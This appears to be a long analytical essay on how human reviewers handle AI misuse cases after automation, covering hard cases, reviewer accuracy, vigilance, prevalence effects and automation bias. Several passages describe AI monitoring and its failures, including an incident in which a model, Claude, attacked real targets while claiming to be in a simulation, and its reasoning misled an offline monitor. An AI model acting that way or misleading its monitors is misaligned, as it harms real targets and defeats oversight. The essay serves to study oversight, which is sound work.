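A violent message that may be a joke and a Russian influence campaign behind an Israeli institute are both hard cases, but for different reasons. The message is *ambiguous*, so two careful people can read every word and still disagree. Meta had such a case with a video about a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Its automated systems flagged the video 45 times, and two reviewers then reached opposite decisions. Subject experts found no violation, and Meta's Oversight Board upheld that decision in 2024.

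Other cases are hard because of *missing context*, meaning that the reviewer can't see the fact that would settle them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a "Social Research Center" that Russian operatives appeared to control through an invented person. The center recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was original research by these recruits. A reviewer could check those publications one by one and find honest work.

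In cases of *deliberate disguise*, someone arranges the evidence to mislead. OpenAI's February 2026 report on accounts it had banned, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes a group that drafted English emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy's employees. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, although Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones, and they were mostly active during mainland business hours. Someone who read only the emails would have missed both clues.

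A case may also just take longer to investigate. In the same OpenAI report, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar used one prompt to generate seven short posts, and OpenAI's staff found six of them on six different X accounts. Matching one post to one account is easy, but an investigator has to do it many times to see the network.

Each difficulty calls for a different kind of help. An investigator with more time can finish a long case, and looking up an account's owner may give a reviewer the missing context, but neither will settle whether an ambiguous joke is a threat. Long investigations mostly add hours of work, while ambiguity and disguise lead to more mistakes.

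### Bainbridge's leftover tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known reason to expect the cases left to people to be harder. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. An engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much of their job as possible. The operators keep whatever the engineer could not work out how to automate, which can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support.

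Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong, which tends to call for unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that an operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at these times. Taking away the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts even harder. People who run a plant by hand keep track of what it is doing and what they will need to do next, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up this understanding. Someone who steps in only when an alarm sounds has to start without it.

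*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that the problems had persisted despite large improvements in the technology's speed and reliability. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the argument for present-day readers. Neither fact establishes how well the argument applies to misuse review, where some of its premises hold better than others.

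One premise is that designers automate the tasks they can specify. This describes blocklists and hash-matching well. It also fits Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, in which the company lists difficult decisions among its reviewers' jobs and says its technology does well at detecting repeated violations and obviously graphic content. Meta is describing its own system here and gives no figures. But a trained classifier doesn't need a full specification, because it learns from examples, which at Meta come from reviewers' decisions. A type of case that needed a person last year may therefore not need one now.

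People often have little trouble with the cases that defeat software, so the cases left to them aren't necessarily hard. In *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Star, a moderator described a tool that should have flagged a speedometer reading of 200 kilometres per hour but pointed to the low fuel gauge instead, a mistake any driver could have corrected. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment suggests the same, since human raters improved the results on the statements where the AI was unsure.

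Of the 13 moderators Bloomberg interviewed, 12 said their AI tools made the job harder. One estimated that the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and said colleagues no longer looked at them. The moderators were describing bad tools, and correcting a tool's obvious mistakes adds work without making the videos harder to judge.

The argument is also strongest when people receive only the cases that classifiers can't settle. Bainbridge noted that people may also be kept because automating some tasks costs more than it is worth, or because the public may not accept a risky system with no human in it. AI companies have similar reasons. If a company wants a person to approve every report to the police, that person will see many explicit threats that a classifier could have recognised alone.

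Bainbridge's problem of operators losing track of the plant's current state applies only partly to misuse detection. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to act, while a researcher reading an agent's log days later has time to go through all of it. A reviewer facing an apparently imminent shooting is much closer to Bainbridge's operator, because they have to reconstruct weeks of conversation quickly.

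### The same skill on a different mix

Automation can make reviewers look much worse, even if their skill stays the same, by changing which cases they review. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 cases and get 98% of the 800 easy ones and 75% of the 200 hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 93.4%. A classifier then takes over 760 easy cases and 40 hard ones, leaving the reviewers with 40 easy cases and 160 hard ones. If they remain as accurate as before on each type, their overall accuracy falls to 79.6%.

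| Cases that people decide | Easy | Hard | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 800 | 200 | 934 of 1,000 | 93.4% |
| After automation | 40 | 160 | About 159 of 200 | 79.6% |

The reviewers' error rate has tripled, from 6.6% to 20.4%, because the share of hard cases has risen from 20% to 80%. Their accuracy within each group, easy and hard, has not changed. At those two accuracy rates, each additional ten percentage points of hard cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points.

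Human mistakes fall from 66 to about 41 because people decide fewer cases. People would have got about 775 of the 800 automated cases right, so the company makes fewer mistakes overall only if the classifier is right on more than about 97% of them.

The example assumes that the classifier takes mostly easy cases. If it took 80% of each kind, people would handle the remaining 160 easy cases and 40 hard ones, and their accuracy would stay at 93.4%. Their accuracy would rise if software took mainly the cases that people find hard. Hash-matching does something like this, since no person could compare a picture with a huge collection of known abuse images from memory.

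### What investigators find difficult

The AI companies' threat reports are the best evidence that people get hard cases. In its February report, OpenAI found that malicious activity rarely stays on one platform and that some users move between AI models. In mid-October 2025, for example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

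This case combined missing context, disguise and a long investigation. OpenAI's investigators could not prove from the conversation that the campaign existed, so they searched the open internet. On X, Pixiv and Blogspot they found a hashtag from the status report, and they also found accounts from around late October posting memes that fitted the plan. But the user's notes also described Chinese AI models running on the operation's own machines, where OpenAI could not observe them. By the user's assessment, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the surviving evidence was probably incomplete.

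Investigators can also no longer reliably infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A long campaign against many victims used to require a skilled team, but a hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained such campaigns with Claude's help. Two members of a group that targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies, turned out to be undergraduates.

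Stolen access keys make it easier for attackers to pass as legitimate users. The hacktivist, working alone, targeted European political parties and media in a month-long campaign run entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. An investigator who traces such a key to its account finds an innocent customer. Another attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, after breaking into both and extorting them. A reviewer who saw the rewards first could easily have mistaken the attacker for an honest security researcher.

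In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for such clues more systematically. They took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted 13,873 observations of what the users did into the categories of ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage.

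Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. The one account group to score 100, a state-linked espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude chain the stages of an attack together and decide what to do next with little human involvement. ATT&CK has no category for that, so a reviewer using its techniques as a checklist could record every step correctly and still rank the case as ordinary.

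One of the standard categories did indicate higher risk fairly well. The 54 users who had the model help them move from one computer to others inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. But the score measures danger, so a high-risk case is not necessarily hard to recognise.

All of this evidence comes from cases that investigators solved well enough to write about. Anthropic says its September cases are its most notable and novel, and aren't typical misuse. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map, which probably excluded the ones that puzzled investigators most. The threat reports may therefore make the average case look more elaborate than it is and understate how opaque the worst ones are. They also don't compare these cases with the ones classifiers settled alone, so readers can't tell from them how much harder the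 cases left to people are.

### Easy cases in the queue

Reviewers' queues also contain many cases that take little thought. Many alerts from OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents came from deliberate tests by its own staff, and a reviewer who can see that a colleague set up the test has little left to decide. According to figures in The Next Web, Anthropic's own teams and red-teaming accounted for 95% of the high-risk transcripts in its rescan of contractors' conversations, so a quick check of who wrote them explained nearly all of the alarming content.

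Some real misuse is just as obvious. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

A second-stage filter like Anthropic's removes common kinds of false alarm, which are likely to be the ones a person would dismiss fastest. The false alarms that remain probably look more like real misbehaviour, so they are harder to judge. But the filter also raises the share of real cases in the queue, and if these are blatant, reviewers will settle many of them quickly.

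The cases left to people may well be blatant, because Anthropic designed the last stage to show its researchers the most concerning actions. An agent that uses a stolen password and writes that it has no permission will rank above one that makes a slightly odd change to research code. The roughly 50 logs that people read each week could therefore be easier to judge than the misbehaviour they never see. A company that sends people only the cases its classifier is unsure about would leave them with the harder ones.

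### The missing measurement

No AI company has published a direct measurement of whether its reviewers' cases became harder after automation. To measure this, a company would mix random samples of cases from before and after the change and have the same reviewers judge them without knowing which period each case came from. This would keep changes in the reviewers from being mistaken for changes in the cases. The company would then compare the reviewers' decisions with answers established by a more thorough investigation, and record how long each case took and how often reviewers disagreed.

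Other fields offer only indirect evidence. In content moderation, the evidence consists of Meta's general statement about difficult decisions and the interviews with moderators. In fraud detection, Sharma's experiment suggests that transactions with intermediate scores were hard for two kinds of software, but no human investigators took part. Sweden's breast-screening trial is a good sign for automated triage in general, but radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial did not measure how people do on only the cases that software leaves to them.

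The view that people are left with harder cases rests on the fact that removing easy cases raises the average difficulty of the rest, on a plausible argument from industrial plants, and on threat reports about unusual cases. The support is strong for investigators, who take over when single conversations are no longer informative. Whether the view holds for reviewers working through a queue depends on what the company automates, and the company would have to measure its own queue to find out.

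### Errors that monitors and people share

A case can also be hard for a person for the same reason that the software got it wrong. One example is the security test in which Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

Anthropic's first analysis made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. According to a letter from Casar, the company began its review on July 23, a week before it published. With more time, its researchers changed the evidence shown to the model and reran it from the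 same points. They concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against it.

The same text had misled both the analysts and the monitor. The analysts had not deferred to the monitor, since Anthropic ran that test later. Shared errors matter because companies usually count on a second check to catch what the first one missed. Suppose a monitor misses 50 of 1,000 harmful logs and people then read all 50. If people miss a random 10% of those, only five get through. If half of the logs that misled the monitor also mislead people, 25 get through.

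Errors that monitors and people share also distort audits. When people read unflagged logs to find out what a monitor missed, they count only the misses they recognise. If a convincing explanation in the log misleads the auditor too, the auditor records the miss as a correct decision, and the audit overstates the monitor's accuracy. Anthropic's researchers found few important misses when they read transcripts chosen without a model's score. This is reassuring about blatant misbehaviour, but less so about misbehaviour that comes with a convincing explanation.

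A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged far more of what the model had done. A human reader could also form an opinion of the actions before reading the model's account of them. Ignoring the reasoning altogether would be a mistake, though, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

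### Targets set on the old mix

Companies that manage reviewers by accuracy and speed can misjudge them badly after automation. If the reviewers in the earlier example had a target of 90% accuracy, they would meet it with 93.4% before the company added the classifier and miss it with 79.6% afterwards. A manager might send them for retraining or blame fatigue, even though their skill and effort hadn't changed.

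A weaker reviewer can even score higher than stronger ones. A reviewer who gets 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones right, working on a queue that nobody has automated, would score 89%. That is more than nine points above the stronger colleagues who now handle the cases left after automation. A company that promotes by score would promote the weaker reviewer.

Speed targets go wrong in the same way. Suppose an easy case takes two minutes and a hard one takes 12. The old mix averages four minutes a case, so a company might reasonably expect a reviewer to complete 15 cases an hour. The new mix averages ten minutes, so the same person working at the same pace completes six. The 1,000 original cases took about 67 hours, and the 200 that remain take about 33. Automation has removed 80% of the cases but only half of the work, so a company that cuts its review staff by 80% will have far too few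 reviewers.

If the company also keeps the four-minute target, reviewers have to save time somewhere. Leaving a doubtful case alone is usually quicker than gathering the evidence for a ban, and nobody appeals when a reviewer overlooks harm. The company could therefore report a fast queue and few successful appeals while its reviewers were missing more of the harmful cases.

One remedy is to set separate expectations for easy and hard cases. The company has to grade each case's difficulty before it looks at the reviewers' decisions, for example by checking whether several experts judging the case independently agree. If it labelled cases hard because reviewers got them wrong, it would excuse every mistake. It also has to regrade samples whenever it changes a threshold or a filter, since each change alters the mix of easy and hard cases.

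Truly ambiguous cases are hard to score this way, because the company may not have a right answer to score against. The decision on the Pakistani video had to go against one of the two reviewers who disagreed about it, but that is weak evidence of the reviewer's ability. For such cases a company can judge whether the reviewer found the relevant facts, applied the right rule and asked for help when the evidence was insufficient. Scoring should also allow for missing context. A reviewer who cleared a think tank's post in June should not be marked down for a connection to Russia that investigators discovered in August.

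## Lapses of attention and rare targets

Reviewers can miss a clear, undisguised case because they have been reading for too long, or because harmful cases are so rare that they have stopped expecting one. Psychologists treat these as separate problems. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as a person spends longer watching for rare signals. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long the person has been working.

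A reviewer who catches nine in ten threats at 9:00 but only seven in ten at 9:40 shows a vigilance decrement, and a break might help. If the same reviewer instead catches nine in ten all day in a queue full of threats, but only seven in ten all day in a queue with few, that is a prevalence effect. A break would not address the cause, because threats would be just as rare afterward.

Fatigue and boredom are distinct from a decline in detection. They can contribute to missed cases, but a tired or bored reviewer may still catch everything, and reviewers may miss a rare target even when they are fresh. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* defines mental fatigue as a state that builds gradually during tedious but demanding work. Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of having too little to hold one's interest.

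### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied British radar operators, who had to watch a screen for hours in case a faint echo appeared. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, about one a second, and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and detection had dropped noticeably after the first half hour. As Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

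Other laboratories found similar declines with lights, tones and digits. The drop usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over half an hour of monotonous work.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who catches fewer harmful cases may have become worse at recognizing them, or may want more evidence than before. *Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1950s, separates these two explanations. In a simple example, each case has a score for how suspicious it looks to a particular reviewer. Harmless cases average 0 and harmful ones average 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless cases look more suspicious than some harmful ones.

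*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer calls a case harmful. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the averages, at 1, and a stricter one lies higher.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Harmful cases caught | False alarms among harmless cases |
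|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Criterion one unit stricter | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Less able, with as many false alarms as the neutral reviewer | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The strict reviewer and the less able one both catch half of the harmful cases, so only their false alarms distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that many laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity and criterion reliably. A company has the same problem if it counts only the harmful cases its reviewers catch. A sensitivity of 2 is slightly high for this kind of work. People sorting phishing emails in *The Geometry of Suspicion* averaged 1.62, which at a neutral criterion means catching 79% of the malicious emails and wrongly flagging 21% of the legitimate ones.

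Strictness can also be the right choice when harmful cases are rare. Take 1,000 cases and, as before, count each missed harmful case as 1,000 units of harm and each wrongful action as 50. If 1% of the cases are harmful, the neutral reviewer's mistakes total about 9,400 units and the strict reviewer's about 6,100, because the neutral reviewer acts against 157 harmless users. If 15% are harmful, as in the filtered queue of the earlier example, the strict reviewer does worse, with a total of about 76,000 units compared with about 30,500 for the neutral reviewer.

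### What changes during a long watch

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes as a watch goes on. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in the 1970s that people consistently adopted a stricter criterion, and that this change often explained the whole fall in detection. See and colleagues (1995) reached a different conclusion from 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. According to Klein and Feltmate, sensitivity fell in the vast majority of these conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

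That is a fairly large effect by the usual conventions. But See and colleagues measured it against the random variation within each experiment, so it cannot be converted into a share of missed targets. The effect also depended on the task. When people judged symbols such as digits and could see everything they had to compare, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest pace and about 0.5 at the fastest.

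Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Thomson and colleagues pointed out that people in modern vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms. If they become stricter, their false alarms can hardly fall, so only their detections drop, and the standard formula then gives a lower sensitivity. They tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals and showing some of them tempting lures, the names of other creatures. Judged on the targets and lures alone, people became stricter but no less able to tell the two apart. Other researchers disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think that rejecting every finding of lost sensitivity goes too far.

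Psychologists also dispute the cause of the decrement. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a 2008 paper by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, argues that watching uses up attention faster than a person can restore it, and points out that people rate these apparently simple tasks as demanding. Other psychologists think the work is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. Mackworth's telephone call fits both accounts, since it gave people a rest and a change.

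The two accounts make opposite predictions about what happens when software removes the easy cases from a queue. If attention runs out, reviewers will tire sooner on the harder cases that remain. If the mind wanders from dull work, those cases could keep them more alert. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as a central open question after more than 75 years of research. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks.

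### The decrement outside the laboratory

Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas a log stays on the screen and a reviewer can scroll back. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and breast screening, where the image remains until the radiologist moves on.

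Experiments may also exaggerate the decrement because participants tend to start out expecting more targets than they get, and they say "yes" less often as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. An experienced reviewer already knows that harmful cases are rare, so their detection rate might stay steady through a shift but be low from the start.

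Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) looked for the decrement in real work, in a trial of more than a million women screened for breast cancer in England. Two people read each batch of mammograms. For some batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would not both reach the same mammograms at the end of a session. This did not increase the number of cancers found, and detection did not decline as readers worked through a batch. Mammogram readers resemble log reviewers more closely than radar operators do, so the trial is a good reason to doubt that a large decrement occurs in ordinary review.

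*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an AI agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, and that people need to assess what it does while it is running. Someone who supervises an agent live, watching commands scroll past for an hour in case one deletes the wrong folder, has a task much like the one Mackworth studied.

### Missing targets because they are rare

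The prevalence effect has firmer support. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later work by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. They missed considerably more when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they needed stronger evidence before reporting a weapon.

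People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. Eye-tracking studies covered in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that when targets were rare, people looked at fewer of the objects in each image and were quicker to decide that no target was present. A log reviewer with the same habit would skim the middle of a long log.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found it in US airport security officers and trained radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted mammograms with known answers into a hospital's normal workload, where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they saw the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*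 mentions a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, but this comes from undercover tests in which agents were trying to get forbidden items through, so rarity is only one possible cause.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, with an effect size of 1.80, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. But Caruso and colleagues calculated that almost any new study should find people stricter with rare targets.

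Adding more reviewers may not help either, because rarity makes them all more likely to miss targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, even though the students knew the percentage in advance. A majority vote of seven students did worse than a single student. If three people each catch 49% of targets independently, a majority vote catches only 48.5%. Acting whenever any one of the three flags an item would catch 87%, but would also produce many more false alarms.

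The experiment closest to security work is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018). Participants did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person at that rate saw only about three attacks, so the result is weak evidence about any individual. Sawyer and Hancock described a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automation stops more attacks, people become worse at noticing the ones that get through.

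The paradox applies to only one part of misuse review, the reading of unflagged conversations. People who do this work are in the same position as the office workers, whose email filter removes harmful messages and so makes attacks rarer in what they read. For people who review flagged cases, the classifier has the opposite effect. It sends them the suspicious cases, which makes harm more common in their queue. In the earlier example, 15% of the cases that reached a person were harmful.

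### Widening the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to count more things as targets. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had previously said were not. In further experiments, the effect persisted when people knew that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers asked them to be consistent and offered them money for it.

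Levari and colleagues found the same effect with written material when they asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and judge 240 short research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Misuse reviewers do similar work when they read a short text and decide whether it breaks a rule.

Feedback seems to explain why rarity makes people stricter about what counts as a target in some experiments and more lenient in others. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people, who judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. As blue dots grew rare, people became stricter when they had feedback and counted more shades as blue when they didn't. Lyu and colleagues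 suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

Widening may be weaker when people have to search for a target. Caruso and colleagues describe several realistic search tasks, such as spotting road hazards, in which withholding feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them more lenient. A log reviewer has to find the relevant action in a long record and then judge whether it counts as misbehaviour. The same reviewer could therefore miss a hidden act of sabotage and treat a clumsy but harmless command as serious.

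### Security analysts and people overseeing coding agents

Security analysts work through queues like those of misuse reviewers, but their best-known problem is alert volume. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) quotes 2023 figures from Vectra AI, a security vendor. The average team received 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. If the figures are right, about one alert in six was real, so rarity was not the main difficulty.

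*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces "alert fatigue" to detection rules designed to miss nothing and teams with limited time. The term covers tiredness, overload, and distrust caused by past false alarms, so complaints of alert fatigue are poor evidence of a vigilance decrement.

An experiment with coding agents is closer to the work of reading AI logs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the visible checks in another third, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the rest. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out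 of five.

Rarity cannot explain these misses, because the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. Fatigue from hours of watching does not explain them either. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Many of them ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

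An obvious failure briefly made people more careful. When a hidden defect came directly after a task that visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just confirmed a serious case will read the next log more carefully, then soon return to normal.

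### Filtered queues, random samples and investigations

A well-filtered queue partly protects reviewers from the prevalence effect. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and the shift was smaller when targets were less rare. When 15% of the queue is harmful, reviewers will probably be less strict about calling a case harmful than participants were in those experiments. If the company switched off the second-stage filter, only 0.9% of the queue would be harmful, which is close to the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. This protection is a benefit of the filter beyond saving time, to be weighed against the harmful cases it discards.

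Appeals reveal false alarms but not missed harm, so the feedback in such a queue is mostly about false alarms. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, this should make reviewers require more evidence before flagging a case. Feedback can also have the opposite effect. Epping and colleagues found that labellers missed fewer rare targets when half of the cases with known answers were positive, so the proportion of positives among seeded cases may affect how much harm reviewers miss.

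Time on task matters more in some queues than in others. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 logs a week between them, so their attention has little opportunity to decline within a session. A contractor who judges short messages at a fixed pace for hours does work more like the laboratory tasks, though the messages stay in view.

The prevalence effect should be worst in a random sample of unflagged logs. In the earlier example, one unflagged conversation in 2 million is harmful, so most readers would never see a real case. Few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, and none of the figures above shows how much people miss at one in 2 million, so they may miss more than 30%.

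These misses weaken the conclusions a company can draw from a clean sample. The earlier limit of one in 1,000, for 3,000 random conversations with no harm found, holds only if readers recognise every harmful case. If they miss 30%, the limit rises to about one in 700, and if they miss half, to about one in 500. The small sample is still the bigger problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which language models label the sampled content and people check selected parts. This allows much larger samples, but the models may miss the same harm as the classifier.

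Category widening could instead make an estimate from a random sample too high. Readers who see hundreds of harmless agent logs without feedback on their judgements may start to record trivial oddities as misbehaviour. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but its readers have widened their idea of misbehaviour, the company could see no improvement. Levari and colleagues gave the same warning about organisations that work to reduce a problem.

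Open-ended investigations are the least like the experiments. Investigators set their own pace, move between different kinds of evidence and usually start from a lead, which gives them good reason to expect wrongdoing. Mackworth's clock and the baggage studies therefore provide little evidence about how well investigators will do. The prevalence effect could still occur within a case, for example when an investigator has to decide how long to search thousands of mostly ordinary accounts for the few that belong to a network.

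Expecting wrongdoing can also lead to false accusations. In the blood cell experiment, another group of students sorted images of which 90% were cancerous, and they labeled more than half of the healthy cells cancerous. An investigator who has confirmed nine accounts in a fraud ring may make the same mistake and add a tenth that belongs to an innocent customer.

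## When reviewers follow a classifier that is wrong

Even a reviewer who is fresh and expects to find harm can repeat a classifier's mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated judgement, or on the absence of a flag, instead of checking the evidence. It leads to *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong flag, for example by suspending a novelist whose fictional ransom note was classified as real. It also leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses harm because nothing was flagged. For example, a reviewer might skim past the command that deleted a colleague's files because the monitor had marked nothing in that part of the log.

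*Complacency* is a related problem, in which people stop watching an automated system closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. It found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A reviewer with a long queue who stops opening the logs behind low-scoring flags is complacent. A reviewer who is paying attention can still show automation bias, for example by opening the log, seeing that the user gave permission, and recording misconduct anyway because the score was high.

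Following a tool that is usually right can also be reasonable. If a classifier gets 95% of cases of some type right and a reviewer working alone gets 85%, the reviewer will make fewer mistakes by always agreeing with the classifier, although the review then adds nothing. But in the filtered queue of the earlier example, only 15% of the flags were right. Suppose a reviewer who checks every case in that queue wrongly acts on 10% of the 429 harmless ones, or 43 users. If the same reviewer accepts one flag in three without checking, they will wrongly act on about 172 users and catch two or three more of the 76 harmful cases.

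### A simulated cockpit

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, eighty students used a simple flight simulator, steering with a joystick, following their position on a map and watching four gauges. Skitka published the work in a journal in 1999 with Mosier and Burdick, and describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid was a set of scripted messages on a 1990s desktop computer, far simpler than any current classifier. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail, but told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

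Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times when it should have spoken up and gave a wrong instruction six times. The averages were:

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
| 88 on which it was right | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
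| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, although instruments they knew to be perfect showed the correct answer on the screen each time. They followed the aid despite underestimating its accuracy. Afterwards they estimated that it had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The students with the aid still did better overall. They got about 11 more events right where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. By a rough calculation, the aid would have become a hindrance if it had failed on about 20 events instead of 12, assuming the students still followed it as they had. A company that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy after introducing such a tool would see the improvement but miss that they were catching fewer than half of the tool's failures.

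Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. But in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong directives. It did not reduce omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not alert them. This makes sense if trained people learn to check the instructions they get, since a missing alert does not prompt them to check anything.

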